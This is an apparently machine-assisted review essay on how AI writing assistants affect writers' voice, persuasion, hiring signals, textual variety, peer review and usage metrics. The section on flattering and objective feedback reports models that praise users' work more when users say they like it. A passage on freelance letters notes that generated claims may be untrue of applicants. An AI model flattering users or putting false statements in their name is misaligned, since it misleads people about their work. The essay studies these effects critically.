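
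A larger AI advantage among the pairs that differed most would not prove that distortion was responsible. In many of those pairs, the writer's own paragraph was probably unusually weak, and almost any competent version would do better.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier American study, tested messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in late 2022. The AI messages moved opinions by about 2 to 4 points out of 100, about as much as messages by ordinary people. In one of the experiments, about 94 percent of readers who saw an AI message thought a human had written it. Yet they saw its author as better informed, more logical, less angry and less unique than the people who wrote the human messages, which largely matches the UK results. The study found no difference in how assertive the authors seemed, however, so the added confidence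 in the UK experiments may be specific to newer models or to opinions that aren't written to persuade.

### A faulty measure or a knowing trade

The conflict could mean that preference is a faulty measure of what writers want, since they chose texts that misrepresented them in ways they had said they disliked. It could also mean that they knowingly accepted seeming a little more extreme in order to seem much clearer and better informed.

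Several results favour accepting the unwelcome changes to get the welcome ones. The welcome changes were larger, and the warnings made no difference. When the selection system removed some of both, writers liked the text less. The questions about tolerance also asked about each change separately, and people can dislike a change but still accept it to get others they want. The studies of trust and persuasion suggest that writers even benefited from accepting the unwelcome changes.

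In another experiment, reported in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026), 550 people replied to posts sceptical of vaccines. On a seven-point scale, people with AI help rated their own replies as more effective than unaided writers rated theirs (about 6.1 compared with 5.7), but less authentic in tone (about 5.8 compared with 6.3). People who thought their reply more effective were more willing to post it, whereas authenticity of tone made no clear difference. AI help did not make people more willing to post overall, and the gain in effectiveness may have been too small to do so.

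The warnings are weaker evidence than they appear. They described what AI tends to do without showing writers how it had changed their own paragraphs. A shift of 4.5 points in extremity came from averaging a very large number of ratings, and no writer could measure that by rereading one paragraph. Even the larger shift in confidence was only about a third of the standard deviation among unaided paragraphs. A writer who believed the warning might have looked for extreme wording, found nothing obvious and concluded that her paragraph was fine.

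The writers' opinions may also have changed. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which writing with AI changed both the views people expressed and the views they held afterwards. A writer who read a confident argument for her side might have become more confident herself, and then sincerely reported that the argument reflected her opinion better than her own paragraph did.

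Writers most likely preferred the AI's version because they could see that it was clearer and more confident, but not how much more extreme it would make them look to strangers. If so, their preference is a reasonable measure of whether they liked the text as a whole, but a poor measure of whether they accepted each of its effects. Researchers could test this by showing writers how readers had rated both versions of their paragraph and letting them choose again. Writers who still picked the AI's version would be knowingly accepting that it made them look more extreme.

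The balance may also depend on the occasion. The participants wrote to strangers about assigned political topics, and might have edited much more if they had been posting under their own names. Röttger and colleagues recruited only people in the UK and used models from mid-2025, so the distortions could differ with newer models or with readers elsewhere.

### Readers of job profiles, admissions essays and fiction

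Better-looking text does not always mislead readers. van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who joined an online job market in the summer of 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, were offered a checker that underlined errors in their profiles, suggested fixes and gave some advice on clarity and style. Among people whose profiles the site approved, those offered the checker were 8 percent more likely to be hired.

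Unlike the players in the trust game, these employers could find out whether their impression had been right. If good writing were mainly a sign of ability, as the researchers' "signaling view" holds, the checker would have made weaker workers look stronger and left employers disappointed. But after the job, employers rated workers in both groups about 8.84 out of 10 on average. The result fits the "clarity view", in which better writing helps employers see the abilities workers really have. The jobseekers wrote their own profiles and accepted or ignored each suggestion, so this is good evidence for correction but not much evidence about a model that rewrites the whole text.

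The outcome was different for applicants to an American master's programme in public policy, which prohibited the use of AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran an AI detector on nearly 7,500 applications and scored the essays with an automated grader calibrated to admissions officers' ratings. Essays improved after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. But in the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjustment for hundreds of other details in the applications. Among essays of similar quality, the gap was 2.6 points.

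The office did not use detection software, so Isley and colleagues tested whether its staff could recognise AI writing unaided. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. Given one essay of each kind, they would have been more suspicious of the AI-written one about 70 percent of the time. They also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written than to others, even when the automated grader gave them equal scores. Once the researchers had accounted for suspicion and quality, whether an AI had actually written an essay made no clear difference to its rating.

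This suggests that an applicant could lose marks for sounding like AI even if she wrote every word. The officers may have been unusually alert, though, because the test asked them to look for AI. They may also have become suspicious of essays they already disliked. And the fall in admissions could partly reflect differences between applicants that didn't appear in their files.

Readers' experience also affects which fiction they prefer. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from creative-writing programmes, and three language models imitated passages by 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from a prompt, expert judges who didn't know which passages were AI-generated preferred the human version 82.7 percent of the time, while ordinary readers preferred the AI version. Ordinary readers tended to praise flow and clarity, while experts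 discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) similarly finds a group of mostly expert readers who give more weight to themes and expressive style.

When Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's version 62 percent of the time, so their earlier verdict wasn't a fixed objection to AI prose. A blind panel's ratings therefore depend on its members' taste as well as the quality of the text. If a designer tests an assistant for novelists only on readers who value flow and clarity, their ratings may reflect the same surface quality as the scores they were meant to check.

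## What large text collections show about variety since 2022

Researchers compare large collections of texts from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to find out whether writing in general is becoming less varied. People wrote these texts for their own purposes, not for an experiment. But researchers did not randomly assign who used AI, so a change after 2022 could have other causes.

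### Three collections, month by month

Besides running their rewriting tests, Sourati and colleagues tracked three collections from January 2018:

- 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, up to November 2024
- 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local news sites in the United States, up to November 2023
- 80,238 abstracts of arXiv papers on language processing and computer vision, up to November 2024

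They calculated how much each month's texts varied on the five complexity measures from their rewriting tests. They also used Binoculars, a detector that flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model, to estimate the share of AI-written texts.

Their first test checks for a break at ChatGPT's release by fitting one straight line to variety in the months before and another to variety in the months after. Variety dropped suddenly if the second line starts lower than the first one ended, and began to fall faster if the second line slopes down more steeply.

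The second test, known as a Granger causality test, measures whether AI use helps predict later variety. It starts with forecasts of each month's change in variety based on the changes in earlier months. If adding earlier changes in the AI share makes these forecasts reliably better, AI use has predictive value. Despite its name, the test can't establish a cause, because something else might drive both AI use and variety.

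| Collection | Trend before release | Sudden change at release | Trend after release | Did AI use predict variety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None clear | Falling | Yes |
| Local news | Slight rise | Large drop | Falling | No |
| arXiv abstracts | Falling | None clear | Falling nearly three times as fast | Yes |

The Reddit break is the easiest to connect with AI. Variety had no clear trend before the release and fell steadily afterwards, as it might if people adopted AI gradually.

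The abstracts had been growing more alike since at least 2018, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline in variety, though it may have sped it up. But if the decline was already accelerating for other reasons, fitting separate straight lines before and after any date near the middle of the period would also give a steeper second slope.

In the news series, variety dropped sharply as soon as ChatGPT came out, although local reporters could hardly have adopted it in large numbers within weeks. A change in what Patch published might explain the drop better. The later downward trend was barely significant (*p* = 0.049) and covers only one year.

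### How much the forecasting test can show

Sourati and colleagues used a statistical criterion to set how many earlier months each forecast would use, which gave five for the abstracts and 20 for the other two collections. They suggest that Reddit's longer period reflects slower adoption, but 20 months is the span of past data used in the forecast, not a measured delay between using AI and losing variety.

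Long forecasts also need a lot of data. The published degrees of freedom imply that the Reddit test estimated 41 quantities from 62 usable months. The news test had only about eight more months than quantities to estimate, so it could easily have missed a real link. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may have protected the news articles from AI's influence, but the short series could equally explain why the test found no link.

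Even the successful tests show only that AI use helped to predict changes in variety. The test statistic alone doesn't show whether more AI use came before more variety or less. AI use rose while variety fell, which is consistent with more AI use coming before less variety, but many other things also changed steadily after 2022.

### Other reasons a collection can become less varied

A collection's variety depends on who contributes as well as on how each person writes. Suppose 80 people post stories whose complexity scores vary as usual, and a program adds 20 stories that all score exactly the average. The variance falls by 20 percent, even though none of the 80 people writes any differently. For a company that makes an editing assistant, this case is very different from one in which 100 people polish their own stories until they sound alike.

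Adding AI stories can also increase the variance. In Shan and colleagues' study, wholly AI-generated texts scored two standard deviations above the human average for vocabulary diversity. If the 20 added stories instead scored that far above the human average for complexity, the variance of the whole collection would rise by 44 percent, even if all 20 were equally complex. So a monthly variance can't show how much individual writers have changed.

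The measures may also exaggerate the narrowing. Average complexity rose while its variance fell, and some measures have a maximum. For example, the share of distinct words in a text can't exceed 100 percent. As more texts approach the maximum, they have less room to differ.

In the controlled rewriting tests, the same texts usually became less varied after an AI model rewrote them, so it is plausible that polishing contributed to the decline in variety. To estimate how much it contributed in practice, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and know when they used an assistant.

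### Whether variety will keep falling

Sourati and colleagues expect the narrowing to intensify, because developers will train future models on text that today's models have already influenced. A mathematical model by Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, gives a reason to doubt that this must happen. In one version, each writer settles on a mixture of the style she prefers, *r*, and the AI's style, *q*:

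$$p = (1-\lambda)r + \lambda q$$

Here λ is the pressure to conform. Suppose one writer prefers 20 contractions per 1,000 words, another prefers 4, and the AI uses 2. If λ is 0.5, the writers end up at 11 and 3, so the gap between them halves from 16 to 8.

Now suppose the developer keeps retraining the AI on these two writers' texts, weighted equally. The AI's rate eventually settles at 12 and the writers' rates at 16 and 8, so the gap between the writers is still 8. Retraining has changed the style they both move towards, but not how far apart they remain. If the writers' own preferences also shifted towards what they read, however, the gap could keep shrinking.

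The model also produces the kind of social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser described, in which writers conform more than is good for the group because other people bear part of the harm. An assistant that learns partly from its own user can preserve differences between writers. Thejaswi and colleagues support these results with proofs and simulations, not with data from real writers.

### When AI writes the peer reviews

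AI text can also change what an institution rewards. Abdulhai and colleagues studied this in reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. They used labels from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. The detector classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and more than half of all reviews as involving some AI (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*).

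Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had both fully human and fully AI-generated reviews, and took one of each kind per paper. GPT-4o then identified up to three strengths and three weaknesses cited in each review, using a fixed list of categories. The table shows how often some of these appeared, calculated from the published proportions.

| Point in the review | Human reviews | AI reviews |
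|---|---|---|
| Clarity as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Lack of clarity as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Impact as a strength | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Reproducibility as a strength | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Poor scalability as a weakness | 3% | 7% |

AI reviews focused less on clarity and significance, and more on whether others could repeat the work or use it at a larger scale. If such reviews influence decisions, authors have less reason to make their papers clear. But AI reviews tend to be longer, so they have more points to fit into GPT-4o's three places, and that limit could explain some of the difference.

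The study's results section gives average scores of 4.43 from AI reviews and 4.13 from human ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. That gap of 0.3 is smaller than the full point reported in the abstract. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) does report a gap of about a point in Pangram's data, but it is between the scores AI reviews gave fully human-written papers and the lower scores they gave fully AI-generated ones.

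Emi argues that reviewers must be letting AI form their opinions as well as word them, because AI that only rephrased their opinions would leave the average score unchanged. Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers, but people who let AI write their reviews may be busier, less expert or more generous to begin with. The direction of the gap is also disputed. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a blog post, notes that earlier community analyses found AI reviews harsher than human ones.

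Abdulhai and colleagues treat these reviews as evidence of how AI affects careful professional writing, partly because they believe the conference banned AI-generated reviews. But ICLR's own statement allows reviewers to use a language model if they disclose it and take responsibility for what it produces. The study still shows that AI reviews emphasise different things, but it doesn't show that AI changed opinions that reviewers had already formed.

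### What AI detectors miss

In published tests, the Binoculars detector caught more than 95 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of human ones. Even this low rate of false flags distorts estimates when AI writing is rare. If 5 out of 1,000 stories are AI-written and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will flag about 5 AI stories and 10 human ones. If 200 are AI-written, it will flag about 190 AI stories and 8 human ones. So the estimates of AI use are least trustworthy before ChatGPT's release and in the months just after it, which make up most of the data in the forecasting test.

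Binoculars may also overlook texts that people wrote and AI only polished. Sourati and colleagues reasonably argue that this leads them to underestimate AI use. They also argue that the true narrowing may be greater than they measured, but that doesn't follow. They measured variety across every text in a collection, flagged or not, so missing some AI texts would not hide any of the narrowing.

Pangram's detector for reviews is designed to distinguish light, medium and heavy AI editing from full generation. When the company tested it on ICLR reviews from 2022, it misclassified about 1 human review in 1,000 as lightly edited, about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. These are the company's own figures, and they measure only how often the detector flags human writing, not whether it can distinguish a reviewer who dictated detailed notes to an AI from one who pasted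 in the paper and asked for a verdict.

Detectors' percentage scores can also mislead. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, found that 273 of 969 position papers submitted in 2026 had a Pangram score of 100 percent. NeurIPS explains that this score means the detector found AI text in every section of the paper, not that AI wrote every word. Because detectors can produce false positives, ICLR uses them only to choose papers and reviews for people to check. That is sensible for individual cases, while a study of thousands of texts can tolerate some random errors. Even in a large study, though, "AI-generated" doesn't describe precisely what each writer did.

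### Complex prose in research papers

Readers often treat skilled writing as a sign of skilled work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this using manuscripts from three repositories. Papers written without AI help were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed venue if their writing was more complex, but AI-assisted papers with more complex writing tended to get lower assessments from reviewers.

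The study concludes that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. Reviewers may instead recognise the style and mark it down, as the admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study did with essays they suspected were written with AI. Researchers with weaker results may also rely more on AI. Under any of these explanations, an editor who uses complex prose as a quick sign of quality will be misled, but only the study's explanation implies that the prose was hiding anything.

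Emi likewise found that ICLR papers with more AI text received lower scores, but notes that the cause could be hurried research rather than the writing itself. Neither finding shows that AI editing lowers the quality of a particular paper. To test that, researchers would need to give reviewers the same results in edited and unedited prose.

Emi makes a similar argument about review length. A long review used to be a sign that the reviewer had thought hard about the paper, but AI can produce one in seconds, and authors then have to search it for useful criticism.

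### Job applications that no longer show effort

Freelance job markets offer better evidence, because researchers can see how long people spent on their applications and who got the work. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. They draw on the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling. If tailoring a letter takes effort, and capable workers find that effort more worthwhile, employers can use well-tailored letters to identify them. If AI removes almost all of that effort, everyone can send a good letter, and employers can no longer identify capable workers this way.

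A language model scored letters on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had understood the task, and four were general, such as clear English and a professional tone. The combined score gave tailoring twice the weight of the general criteria, but letters that were almost exact copies of the worker's other applications got no credit for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT's release, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Workers who spent longer on a letter tended to tailor it better, and well-tailored letters predicted successful work. In the later sample, from March 2024 onwards, the same increase was worth about $15, and the score no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. The study's abstract says employers no longer valued tailoring highly,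 but they had not stopped valuing it altogether.

Before ChatGPT, employers valued evidence that an applicant had read the job description. They showed no significant willingness to pay more for the four general criteria, which included good English. A worker could send the same polished letter to a hundred employers, so its quality was weak evidence of her interest in any of them.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with letters that carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers won 19 percent fewer jobs, and the least able fifth won 14 percent more. Because these results are simulated, they don't measure what AI has done. The real market also changed in other ways after ChatGPT's release. The average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29, and the share of applications from people the site had never matched with a job rose from 13 to 21 percent.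 These new applicants could account for some of the fall in the value of letters.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers a shorter period on the same platform, so a change in applicants is a less likely explanation. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on certain paid plans a button that generated a tailored letter. The researchers examined 5.8 million applications from the three months before the launch and the five months after, and measured tailoring by how many important words a letter shared with the job description.

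Access to the button made letters more tailored, especially for workers who had previously sent generic ones. The link between tailoring and getting a reply weakened by 52 percent, and the link with getting a job offer disappeared. Employers relied more on workers' past ratings, which favours established workers over newcomers.

Employers also gave less credit for tailoring in letters written without the button. The link between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 36 percent for those letters, compared with 70 percent for letters written with the button. Some workers who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT instead, but others presumably tailored their letters by hand and still lost part of the benefit. Thejaswi and colleagues describe this kind of harm to other people.

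The evidence isn't conclusive about what caused the 52 percent fall. The figure comes from comparing the market before and after the launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks earlier. But the fall appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had hired recently and so were better placed to notice that letters had changed. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs. That differs from the simulation, in which wages fell by 5 percent, though letters in the real market still carried some information and the study covered only a few months.

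The two studies also suggest that a tailoring score can miss what makes a letter effective. Most workers submitted the letters the button generated with little or no editing. Galdin and Silbert found that when the same person wrote several letters with the button, those that took longer scored lower for quality. Cui and colleagues found that the same person was more likely to receive an offer after spending longer on editing. Workers may spend more time on jobs that suit them, so the editing may not have caused the offers. Still, a company that trained its letter-writing tool to maximise such a score could discourage the edits that employers liked.

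These results seem to conflict with van Inwegen and colleagues' experiment, in which a writing checker helped jobseekers get hired without disappointing employers. The difference may be that the checker removed distracting errors like "its a wreck" from profiles people had written themselves, whereas the button on Freelancer.com produced the evidence of effort itself, even for people who had barely read the job description. When an assistant writes a sentence like "I was excited to read about your project", the claim may be untrue of the applicant.

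## What usage records, surveys and interviews say about writers' goals

A finished letter or story doesn't show which words an assistant supplied, or whether the writer wanted them. Companies can trace the words by logging what people do with each suggestion, but researchers have to ask people what they wanted.

### What a log leaves open

A product team can record what a writer does when a suggestion appears and what happens to the text afterwards, but each record has more than one plausible explanation.

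| What the log records | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The writer did not take a suggestion | She disagreed with it | She was typing and never read it |
| She accepted it | It was what she wanted | It seemed harmless and she was in a hurry |
| She altered it after accepting it | It did not sound like her | It got a fact wrong or gave her a better idea |
| She undid it | It was a bad suggestion | She had pressed the key by accident |
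| It was still there when she finished | She was happy with it | She did not reread the text |

People often edit text to correct facts. In Baumler and colleagues' experiment with vows and apology letters, people reported correcting factual content in about 31 percent of the texts they edited. A team that treated every edit as a complaint about style would have misread many of those edits.

Acceptance also depends on how many suggestions the assistant shows at once. In an email experiment reported in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021), people used 10 percent of suggestions when they saw one phrase at a time, and picked a phrase from 19 percent of the lists when they saw six. They were also much less likely to alter a phrase chosen from six than one shown alone, perhaps because one of the six was usually closer to what they meant.

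*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) reports that people accepted 136 AI suggestions that answered a user's comment, but only 16 that the AI made unprompted. It attributes the difference to requested suggestions being about the passage the user is already working on. A company could therefore raise its acceptance rate by offering suggestions only on request, without improving the model.

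Researchers define an "accepted" suggestion differently. The email experiment counted a suggestion only if it stayed in the final text. *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023) counted it as soon as the writer inserted it, even if she later edited or deleted it. In *I, Robot?* (2025), a researcher's study of their own AI-powered communication aid, the log kept only totals for each message. If the aid offered five words and the user took two, then offered seven and the user took six, the log recorded eight words out of twelve, which didn't show that the second suggestion had been much better than the first.

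### Two assistants with the same acceptance rate

Suppose assistants A and B each offer a different writer 100 ten-word suggestions for a report, and each writer accepts 40. A's writer leaves all 40 unchanged. B's writer later replaces every word in 20 of them. Both finished reports are 1,000 words long.

*AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) defines three measures that apply here. The acceptance ratio is the share of suggestions the writer accepts. Revision intensity is the share of accepted words she later revises, and AI reliance is the share of the final text made up of unchanged AI words.

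| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance ratio | 40% | 40% |
| Revision intensity | 0% | 50% |
| AI reliance | 40% | 20% |

A team that logged only acceptances would rate the two assistants as equally good. The other measures distinguish them but don't show which one served its writer better. If B suggested "restoring our grandfather's boat" and its writer changed it to "fixing up grandad's boat", she was probably putting her own voice back. If she changed "boat" to "canoe", B had made a factual mistake. She might also have wanted only a rough version to work from, in which case B did its job. A's suggestions may have gone unedited because they were excellent or because nobody reread the report.

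The team could learn more by examining the rewrites. If a writer restores contractions or words she uses elsewhere, the assistant's version may not have sounded like her, but only she could confirm why she made the changes.

### What the makers of assistants have published

*Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google evaluated Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests the rest of a phrase as someone types. Using stored emails, Google measured the models' perplexity on what people had written and how often a suggested phrase was identical to the words the person had typed next, a metric called ExactMatch. After launch, Google tracked how often people clicked on suggestions and how much typing they avoided, which came to more than a billion characters a week.

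ExactMatch comes closer to measuring voice than an error count does, because an assistant scores higher when it predicts the writer's own words. But Smart Compose makes a suggestion only when the model's confidence is high, and ExactMatch covers only those suggestions, so it provides little information about the unusual phrases that make a person recognisable.

The confidence threshold for showing suggestions also affects the acceptance rate. If an assistant shows 100 suggestions and people take 30, the rate is 30 percent. If it shows only the 40 it is most confident about and people take 20, the rate rises to 50 percent, even though they get less help.

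Google also tried to make the suggestions more personal. It trained a small model on each user's sent emails and blended its predictions with those of the general model:

$$P_{\text{final}} = \alpha P_{\text{personal}} + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{global}}$$

Here each *P* is the probability that a model gives to a possible next word, and α is the weight of the personal model. ExactMatch was highest when α was 0.4. After launch, the click-through rate rose by about 6 percent in relative terms. For example, if people had been taking 20 percent of suggestions, they would now be taking about 21 percent.

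In one published example, the general model completed "Will this work for sm" with "small group", while the blend of the general and personal models suggested "smartcompose". The personal model improved the suggestion because this user often typed that word. Predicting a user's frequent words is useful, but they are only a small part of how somebody sounds.

Chen and colleagues don't publish the click-through rate itself, or how often people later changed what they had accepted. They also don't report asking users whether the suggestions sounded like them. Grammarly has published more about undone suggestions and about its scores, but it also reports no test of whether accepted text sounds like the writer. These accounts don't show whether the companies never measured this or measured it and kept the results private.

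*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared usage logs from GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code, with users' opinions. The rate at which programmers accepted suggestions was the best predictor of how productive they felt. Measures of whether accepted code remained in place predicted this less well. Retention may therefore not always be the better measure, because people may value a suggestion that they go on to rewrite.

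However, the correlation between acceptance and perceived productivity was only 0.24, which leaves most of the variation in perceived productivity unexplained. Code also differs from prose, since a programmer can be satisfied with a line that works even if she would have written it differently.

### Flattering and objective feedback

Companies can also ask users to rate an assistant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested how such ratings relate to the help people get. It compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, set up with different instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement. Two flattering versions praised and agreed with the user, one mildly and one strongly, and an ordinary version had no instructions about its manner.

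In the writing study, 198 people in the United States each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They typed a first draft alone, got feedback from one version of the assistant at least twice, and revised the draft themselves. The assistant could comment on the email but not rewrite it.

People who got objective feedback added an average of 14.7 words, compared with 8.9 for those who used the ordinary assistant, 6.7 for the mildly flattering one and 8.8 for the strongly flattering one. Only the difference between objective and mildly flattering feedback was statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly on a broader measure of how much the text had changed.

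The extra words made no detectable difference to quality. Another language model graded every draft from 0 to 5, with no information about which assistant the writer had used. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average, and final scores were nearly the same in all four groups after Naveed and Fain adjusted for the quality of the first drafts. By their estimate, objective feedback could still be up to about 0.18 points better than ordinary feedback, which would be more than half the average gain. Because no group revised without an assistant, the study can't show how much of that gain came from the AI.

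The ratings come from a separate study, in which 200 other people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with the same four versions. On a five-point scale for respect, the objective version averaged 3.66 and the strongly flattering one 4.47. The objective version also scored lower than all the others for satisfaction, and lower than the ordinary version for trust. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

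The ordinary version may already have been flattering enough. In another test, it gave feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems. When the user said "I really like" the piece, its feedback was more positive than its neutral feedback in 95 percent of comparisons, excluding ties, versus 65 percent for the objective version. A writer who says she loves her opening paragraph is therefore likely to hear that it is good, whatever its quality.

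### What a satisfaction rating measures

People in the discussion study rated their agreement with the statement "Overall, I am satisfied with this conversation." Their ratings can depend on tone as much as on usefulness. The instructions for the objective version were to skip unnecessary praise and to disagree when appropriate, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the lack of praise.

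Asking writers about the text also may not reveal a loss, as happened with the heavy AI users in Abdulhai and colleagues' essay trial. UK writers chose an AI version 63 percent of the time, but this doesn't show that they accepted every change in it.

Approval may still have some value. The email study found no sign that flattering feedback led to worse emails, and if two assistants help equally, it is reasonable to prefer the more pleasant one. But the emails were short and most writers described their English as advanced, so good criticism may have had little to improve. The grader also used a language-test rubric, which covers elaboration, politeness and errors but not whether an email sounded like its sender.

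### Which parts of the work writers want to keep

For *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues interviewed 15 writers about where they wanted help. The researchers divided writing into four processes: planning what to write, translating the plan into sentences, reviewing the result, and monitoring when to move from one process to another.

Writers' answers about AI help depended on what they considered their main contribution. People writing mainly to convey ideas, as in a research paper, wanted to control the planning but were open to help with wording and clarity. People who cared most about form, as in fiction, wanted to control the sentences and the revision, though some would accept help with a story prompt or setting.

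One novelist's sense of ownership over fiction came from "how sentences are sculpted", but the same person was happy to delegate most of the write-up of research papers because their conventions were so rigid. The goal depended more on the document than on the person, so averaging the novelist's acceptances in a usage log across both kinds of writing would not show what they wanted from either.

Writers also disagreed about whether grammar was part of voice. A hobbyist fantasy writer called grammar and spelling "inconsequential" and was glad to leave them to AI. A novelist deliberately broke grammatical rules, sometimes using a comma where a strict editor would want a full stop, and did not want AI to change those choices. The same correction could save the hobbyist some tedious work but damage the novelist's prose.

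Writers gave up more control when they were short of time, the task was unimportant, or they lacked confidence in a skill. One journalist let Gmail finish emails with "Yours sincerely" and laughed at the irony of pressing a key to be sincere. The journalist made this choice knowingly, and it had little to do with how they wanted an article to sound.

The systems researchers build don't always match these preferences. Reza and colleagues also reviewed 109 papers on AI-assisted writing. Half of the 20 creative-writing systems they classified were active co-writers, producing text for direct use in the final piece. They considered this approach the most likely to threaten a writer's sense of ownership.

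The interviews show why people set these limits, but not how common each preference is. All 15 writers were under 35 and had already used AI writing tools, so the study left out people who refuse to use them.

### Authenticity as a way of working

Professional writers often see authenticity in how they work as well as in the finished text. In *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 of them, including novelists, a poet and a screenwriter. Each also wrote two passages of about 200 words with suggestions from GPT-4. For one passage, the researchers personalised the suggestions by giving the model a sample of the writer's work.

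In the researchers' summary of their definitions, 16 of the 19 writers connected authenticity with expressing their own self, experience or feelings. Eight mentioned text that was recognisably theirs, which is what a style embedding is meant to capture, and six mentioned who had produced the content. A program could therefore match a writer's style perfectly and still not meet most of these writers' definitions of authenticity.

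Most of the writers thought that AI-assisted work could still be authentic if they contributed more than the AI did. They didn't measure their contribution by the number of words they typed. One described it as "content gatekeeping", deciding what goes into the piece and what stays out. By this standard, a writer who considers 50 suggestions and keeps five may feel full ownership of a paragraph that contains many AI words, even though a high AI reliance score would suggest the opposite.

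The writers also had a reason to describe themselves as being in charge. Their income depends on their authorship, and all of them expected some negative reactions from readers or clients if they used AI. Their definitions are good evidence of what they value, but weaker evidence of how carefully they check each suggestion.

### When people decline AI wording

*Nonslop* used a game to test what people do when using AI words counts against them. As players answered short prompts, a small language model displayed a likely next word. On the easy setting, using that word triggered a warning and added to a visible tally. On the hard setting, the game also blocked the word.

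Of 214 responses by 74 players, 73.8 percent contained no attempt to use a suggested word. Players made an average of 0.79 attempts per response to prompts that asked for an explanation and 0.12 to creative prompts. This fits the distinction Reza and colleagues drew between conveying ideas and crafting sentences, but the creative figure is based on only two attempts in 17 responses.

The game seems to have counted typing any suggested word as an attempt, even when it was not deliberate. An explanation often has an obvious next word, so some players may have been caught using a word they had already thought of.

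The paper suggests that people may accept so many suggestions in commercial tools because of the interface rather than their preferences. That is plausible, but a game that penalises players for using AI words can't show what they would choose without the penalty. Many responses were also only a few words long, which left little opportunity to use a suggestion.

Seven players answered a survey afterwards, and their strategies included using synonyms and restructuring sentences when the game suggested a word they might have used. The game's log would record no attempt then, even though the suggestion had changed what the player wrote. Writers who avoid words that now sound like AI may be doing the same thing outside the game.

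### Writers for whom polish is the goal

About half of the professionals Hwang and colleagues interviewed already used AI regularly to edit their drafts or make them clearer. One did so partly because many clients asked for it. These writers cared about authenticity but also wanted polish, so an assistant that withheld corrections to protect their voices would have served them badly.

Second-language writers may benefit more from suggestions. In the email experiment, non-native speakers of English accepted and kept 17 percent of suggestions, compared with 12 percent for native speakers. Their finished emails contained about 21 suggested words on average, compared with 14. A ready-made phrase probably saves more effort when the writer would otherwise have to search for an idiom or worry about whether it sounds natural.

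Writers may also accept more suggestions because they feel less able to judge or reject them. That may partly explain why Indian writers accepted so many in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The email experiment tested phrase suggestions rather than corrections, so it doesn't show how much these writers wanted to sound like native speakers. Some may want every error fixed but still want to keep an accent in their prose.

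The evidence on dyslexic writers is much thinner. Reza and colleagues' review covers 109 papers, and its discussion of accessibility cites one about support for people with dyslexia. The case for correction is still strong in principle, because a misspelling that a writer would fix if she noticed it is not a stylistic choice.

Usage logs may also be harder to interpret for dyslexic writers. A writer who accepts a correctly spelled but wrong word may not notice the mistake, so a suggestion that stays in the text isn't necessarily one she wanted. Researchers would need to ask her what she had meant to write, and perhaps read the sentence aloud to her.

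Polish can have practical value for people who are judged by their grammar, whether or not they like how it reads. The best evidence is van Inwegen and colleagues' job-market experiment, in which offering jobseekers a writing checker helped them get hired. The experiment measured outcomes rather than what jobseekers wanted, but it is easy to see why they would give up a few writing habits for a better chance of work.

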